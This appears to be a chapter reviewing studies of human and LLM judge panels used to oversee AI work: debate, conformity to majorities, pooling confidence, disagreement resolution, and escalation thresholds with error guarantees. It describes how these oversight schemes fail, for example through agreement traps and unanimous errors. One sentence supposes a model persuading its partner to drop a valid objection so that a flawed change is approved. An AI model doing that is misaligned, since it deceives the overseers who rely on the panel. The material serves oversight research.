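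Participants who talked to one another did not become more accurate. They met in small chat rooms for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Of the 127 participants, six switched to the right answer and seven to the wrong one, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. They had all read the same debate, so they probably had little new evidence to share. The result could be quite different if one person had run the code and the others hadn't.

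For most of the LLM panels, Carro and colleagues used copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed each copy to hold a true or false belief about the topic. In half of the panels, most copies held the false belief, so accuracy started near 50% by design.

| Panels of three copies | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | – |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% | – |
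| Discussion with no need to agree | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Discussion with forced consensus | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |

Debate produced no significant gain under any rule, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. The only significant change in the table is the fall in accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% when judges had to agree. Deadlock may explain some of that fall, because about 4% of the panels never agreed and Carro and colleagues counted them as wrong. These panels could account for up to 16 of the net loss of 19 panels out of 386.

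Judges in the minority changed their answers during discussion far more often than judges in the majority. The rates were 25.1% and 8.2% when the judges did not have to agree, and 53.8% and 5.1% when they did. Being right did not seem to make minority judges less likely to change their answers. In panels of three, minority judges with the true belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while those with the false belief adopted the right answer only 17.7% of the time. That difference was not significant, though, and the instructions may have instilled the false beliefs more strongly.

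Discussion worked better on diverse panels, which mixed five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and gave each judge a different demographic persona. In diverse panels of seven, discussion significantly raised the accuracy of individual judges, from 58.3% to 64.3%. Among seven copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance. Diverse panels of three improved from 59.5% to 63.1%, but not significantly after correction. In the diverse panels of seven, minority judges with the false belief gave way to the majority 27.8% of the time, compared with 11.1% for those with the true belief.

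Carro and colleagues varied the models and the personas at once, so we can't tell which made the difference. They also didn't test voting on diverse panels. If the majority is usually right, judges who drift towards it become more accurate, but a vote would have given the majority's answer anyway, so the six-point gain may be no larger than a vote would have produced.

The planted beliefs limit all of these results. Without planted beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85.3% of the time before reading any debate. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how a shared or isolated error spreads through a panel than of how accurate an ordinary panel would be.

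### How easily models give way

*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that conformity helped groups when members moved to a majority answer that was better than their own, and hurt them when the majority answer was worse. In groups of LLMs, a single move to a worse answer could turn the group's gain into a loss.

Peer pressure is strong even when the peers offer no new evidence. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) asked 23 open models questions, then told each model that several peers unanimously preferred a different answer. When the peers were wrong, models gave up a correct answer on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and on 71.0% of questions that required recalling a fact. Making a model more resistant to peer pressure also makes it reject more of its peers' valid corrections.

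In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people often abandoned a correct judgment when a unanimous group contradicted them, but usually kept it when they had a single ally. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) repeated the test with models facing seven peers.

| Peers who support the right answer | Small models follow the wrong answer | Large models follow the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 7.1% |
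| One | 29.2% | 6.0% |
| Two | 25.2% | 4.3% |
| Three | 15.2% | 1.3% |
| Four | 3.5% | 0.3% |

The small models, with up to 4 billion parameters, seem to have relied on vote counts, since they abandoned the wrong answer only as it lost its majority. The large models, with at least 27 billion, conformed much less and responded to each ally. A panel of small models may therefore do better if its members see one another's reasons but not how many judges hold each view.

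### Following the more confident of two people

When two people disagree, the more confident one could decide without discussion. Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues (2014), in *Does interaction matter?*, tested this on 29 pairs of men who knew each other. Both members of a pair watched two brief displays, privately decided which one contained a pattern with slightly higher contrast, and marked their confidence on a five-step scale. When they disagreed, one of them, chosen at random, decided for the pair. In 14 pairs he saw only his partner's answer and confidence, while in the other 15 they could also talk.

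The researchers measured each man's sensitivity to differences in contrast and divided the weaker member's sensitivity by the stronger's. A ratio of 1 means the two were equally sensitive.

| Ratio of sensitivities | Following the more confident member |
|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | About as good as the real pair's decisions |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Better than the stronger member alone, but worse than the real pair |
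| Below 0.6 | Worse than the stronger member alone |

These boundaries are approximate because they come from lines fitted to only 29 pairs. The shortcut fails for unequal pairs because the weaker member is sometimes more confident. Real pairs partly avoided this by favoring the member whose confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. This tendency explained about 30% of the variation in whose answer they followed.

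Talking made no significant difference, so most of the pairs' gain apparently came from seeing each other's confidence and knowing how far to trust it. A panel with good records of each overseer's past accuracy could get much of the same benefit by recalibrating the confidence they state. Both members of each pair had seen the same thing, as in Carro's experiment, so talking could add little.

Bang and colleagues also examined the effect of rescaling everybody's confidence to the same average and spread, as in Koriat's experiments. Rescaling slightly helped pairs of similar ability and slightly hurt unequal ones. If one member is more confident on average because he is better at the task, rescaling removes that information.

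### Looking for the source of the disagreement

In a debate, both sides have to keep defending their answer even if the other side convinces them. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, propose a procedure modeled on human mediation instead. Two strong models that disagree go through these steps before a weaker judge decides:

1. Each model reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, which is the premise, step or smaller question that they really disagree about.
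2. Each updates its confidence and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's.
3. Each writes a new argument.
4. They repeat this until they agree, for at most five rounds.

If the disagreement in the running example depends on whether a function can ever receive an empty list, the overseers can check the code that calls it instead of comparing their general impressions of the change.

Jiang and colleagues tested the procedure on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two models was initially right. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, two small models.

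| How the judge decides | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| After a debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| After separate arguments from both models | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| After disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| *Better of the two models, no judge* | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judges and question sets, and in 8 of them the difference was statistically clear. For the first pair of models, however, the judge did better when the two argued without interacting. On average, always accepting the better model's answer would have been slightly more accurate than the whole procedure, though this requires knowing which model is better.

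The judge also contributed very little. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 out of 607. More than a third of those answers were wrong. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap, in which one of two models starts with the right answer but both settle on the wrong one, so a weak judge sees no disagreement to alert it.

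The models' confidence was little help in detecting these traps. Jiang and colleagues converted "high" confidence to 75% and scored it by its squared distance from the outcome. A model that always says "high" would score 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. GLM-4.6 scored about 0.07 and 0.54, so it was almost as confident when wrong as when right.

For the first pair of models, disagreement resolution did 6.3 percentage points better than debate when the judges were weakest, but about 3 points worse when they were more capable, presumably because stronger judges could learn more from hearing both sides. Disagreement resolution also relies on both models honestly looking for the right answer. A model trying to get a flawed code change approved could use the discussion to talk the other out of its objection.

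### Deciding which cases to pass on

Escalation sends hard cases to a further overseer, such as a senior engineer or a more expensive model. If the panel's confidence reaches a threshold, its verdict stands. Otherwise, the case goes to the further overseer. The measure of confidence can be the panel's pooled probability or the share of members who agree.

One way to set the threshold is to compare costs. If the next overseer is always right, escalating a case with a probability p of a flaw is worthwhile when the cost of further review is lower than

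the smaller of p × cost of a miss and (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

If the next overseer makes no mistakes, the panel should escalate when further review would take less time than its best immediate decision would waste on average. Suppose a missed flaw wastes nine hours, a false alarm wastes three, and further review takes one. If the panel averages its members' probabilities, it puts the chance of a flaw at 57%. Blocking the change without review would then waste 0.43 × 3 = 1.3 hours on average, so the panel should escalate. If it adds up their log-odds instead, the chance is 80% and blocking would waste only 0.6 hours, so the panel should block the change itself. Escalation is worth less if the next overseer also makes mistakes.

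Raising the threshold usually makes the accepted verdicts more accurate but reduces coverage, the share of cases that the panel decides itself. For the people who judged AI debates, a threshold of 85 raises accuracy from 61% to 75% but cuts coverage to 28%. If the next overseer were right 90% of the time on the remaining cases, overall accuracy would be about 86%.

A quarter of the confident judgments were still wrong, and a stricter threshold seems unlikely to fix that, since raising it from 75 to 85 improved accuracy by only one point. The 75% accuracy estimate is based on about 60 judgments, so it could easily be off by ten points. LLM judges with a planted false belief were less confident when they were right, so a confidence threshold would have kept mostly their mistakes. Their discrimination scores were between 0.10 and 0.37, where 0.50 means no discrimination.

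### A threshold that limits the error rate

A panel may want a promise that at most, say, 10% of the verdicts it accepts without review are wrong. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, show how to choose a threshold that keeps such a promise with high probability. The method needs a sample of cases with known answers. It starts at a very high threshold and lowers it step by step, and each time it calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be:

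upper bound = the largest error rate R at which the chance of seeing so few errors is still at least δ

Here δ is the accepted risk that the promise fails. In this hypothetical example, the target is 10% and δ is also 10%.

| Confidence threshold | Cases decided | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 3 | 3% | 6.6% |
| 90% | 200 | 12 | 6% | 8.8% |
| 85% | 300 | 27 | 9% | 11.5% |

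The panel should use the 90% threshold. At 85%, the observed error rate is below the target, but the true rate could well be above it. The method stops the first time the bound exceeds the target, so it can't search through many thresholds until one looks good by luck.

Jung and colleagues applied the method to a chain of three judges. Mistral-7B, an inexpensive model, judged each pair of chatbot answers first. If it wasn't confident enough, the pair went to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4 if GPT-3.5 was also unsure. Pairs on which GPT-4 was unsure too received no verdict. The researchers used data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots, and aimed for the judges to agree with people at least 85% of the time. They repeated the test with 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 500 cases for setting the confidence thresholds.

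| Method | Coverage | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on every case | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, whenever its confidence is at least 85% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, threshold set by the observed error rate | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Chain of three, thresholds set by the upper bound | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Taking GPT-4's confidence at face value failed almost every time because GPT-4 was overconfident. Using the observed error rate worked only about half the time, because an estimate is about as likely to be too low as too high. The chain met its target in 91% of splits, close to the promised 90%, and GPT-4 gave only 17.5% of the chain's verdicts. All three models are now old, but the method doesn't depend on which models a panel uses.

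Escalation based on a confidence threshold depends on a good measure of confidence, because a poor one leaves few cases above the threshold. Jung and colleagues asked each judge the same question up to five times, each time with different examples of human preferences, and averaged the probabilities. On one dataset this cut GPT-4's calibration error from 22 percentage points to about 10.

The guarantee applies to the average error rate across all accepted verdicts, so the rate can still be much higher for one kind of case, such as security bugs. It also holds only if new cases resemble the labeled ones. When Jung and colleagues set the thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from another, the method still met its target more than 90% of the time. Moving from small patches to large ones could be a bigger change than switching chatbots.

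A better judge can't always settle the cases that the chain passes on. People agreed with one another 90% of the time on the cases the chain decided, but only 82% of the time on those it passed on. Some of the cases it passed on were presumably matters of taste, for which a panel needs a clearer standard more than a more capable overseer.

### When everyone agrees

Unanimous verdicts from similar models are often unsafe, so the many panels that escalate only when their members disagree can miss errors. When Kohli's nine judges all agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time on the main dataset. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim estimate in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) that ten other LLM judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones.

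*JuryProbe* measures what this means for escalation. Three small open models judged factual claims without sources. Half of the claims were true, and in the other half the researchers had changed a number. All three models accepted the same false claim 3.1 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. When the researchers changed a name instead, the ratio was 18.1. Escalating a claim meant showing the same three models a trusted source and asking them again. The table gives the results for changed numbers.

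| Claims that the panel escalates | Claims checked, out of 300 | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 42.7% | 58.1% |
| Those on which the judges disagree | 140 | 20.1% | 76.2% |
| Those that the majority accepts | 151 | 0% | 58.1% |
| All | 300 | 0% | 100% |

Escalating disagreements still let through a fifth of the false claims, the ones all three judges had accepted. Checking every accepted claim caught all of these and took only slightly more work, but it doesn't recover true claims that the majority wrongly rejected. For code, that tradeoff can be worthwhile because missing a flaw usually does more harm than taking a second look at a good change.

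The zeros are a best case, because the trusted sources directly contradicted the false claims. When a simple search program found the sources for scientific claims, the panel accepted only about 2% of the false claims, down from 21%. But it also accepted only about 30% of the true ones, down from 60%, because the search often missed the relevant evidence.

These checks worked because the judges received new evidence. Sending a case to more judges of the same kind may achieve little. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 84 cases in which one judge model was confidently wrong, and a panel of three other LLMs gave the same wrong answer in 73 of them. The next overseer should therefore have something the first ones lacked, such as the ability to run the code.

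A panel can also send a random sample of its unanimous verdicts to a person to check. If the person checks 50 unanimously accepted changes and finds no flaws, the true share of flawed changes could still be as high as 6%, at the 95% confidence level. Finding five flaws would show that agreement among the panel's members is not a reason to skip a review.
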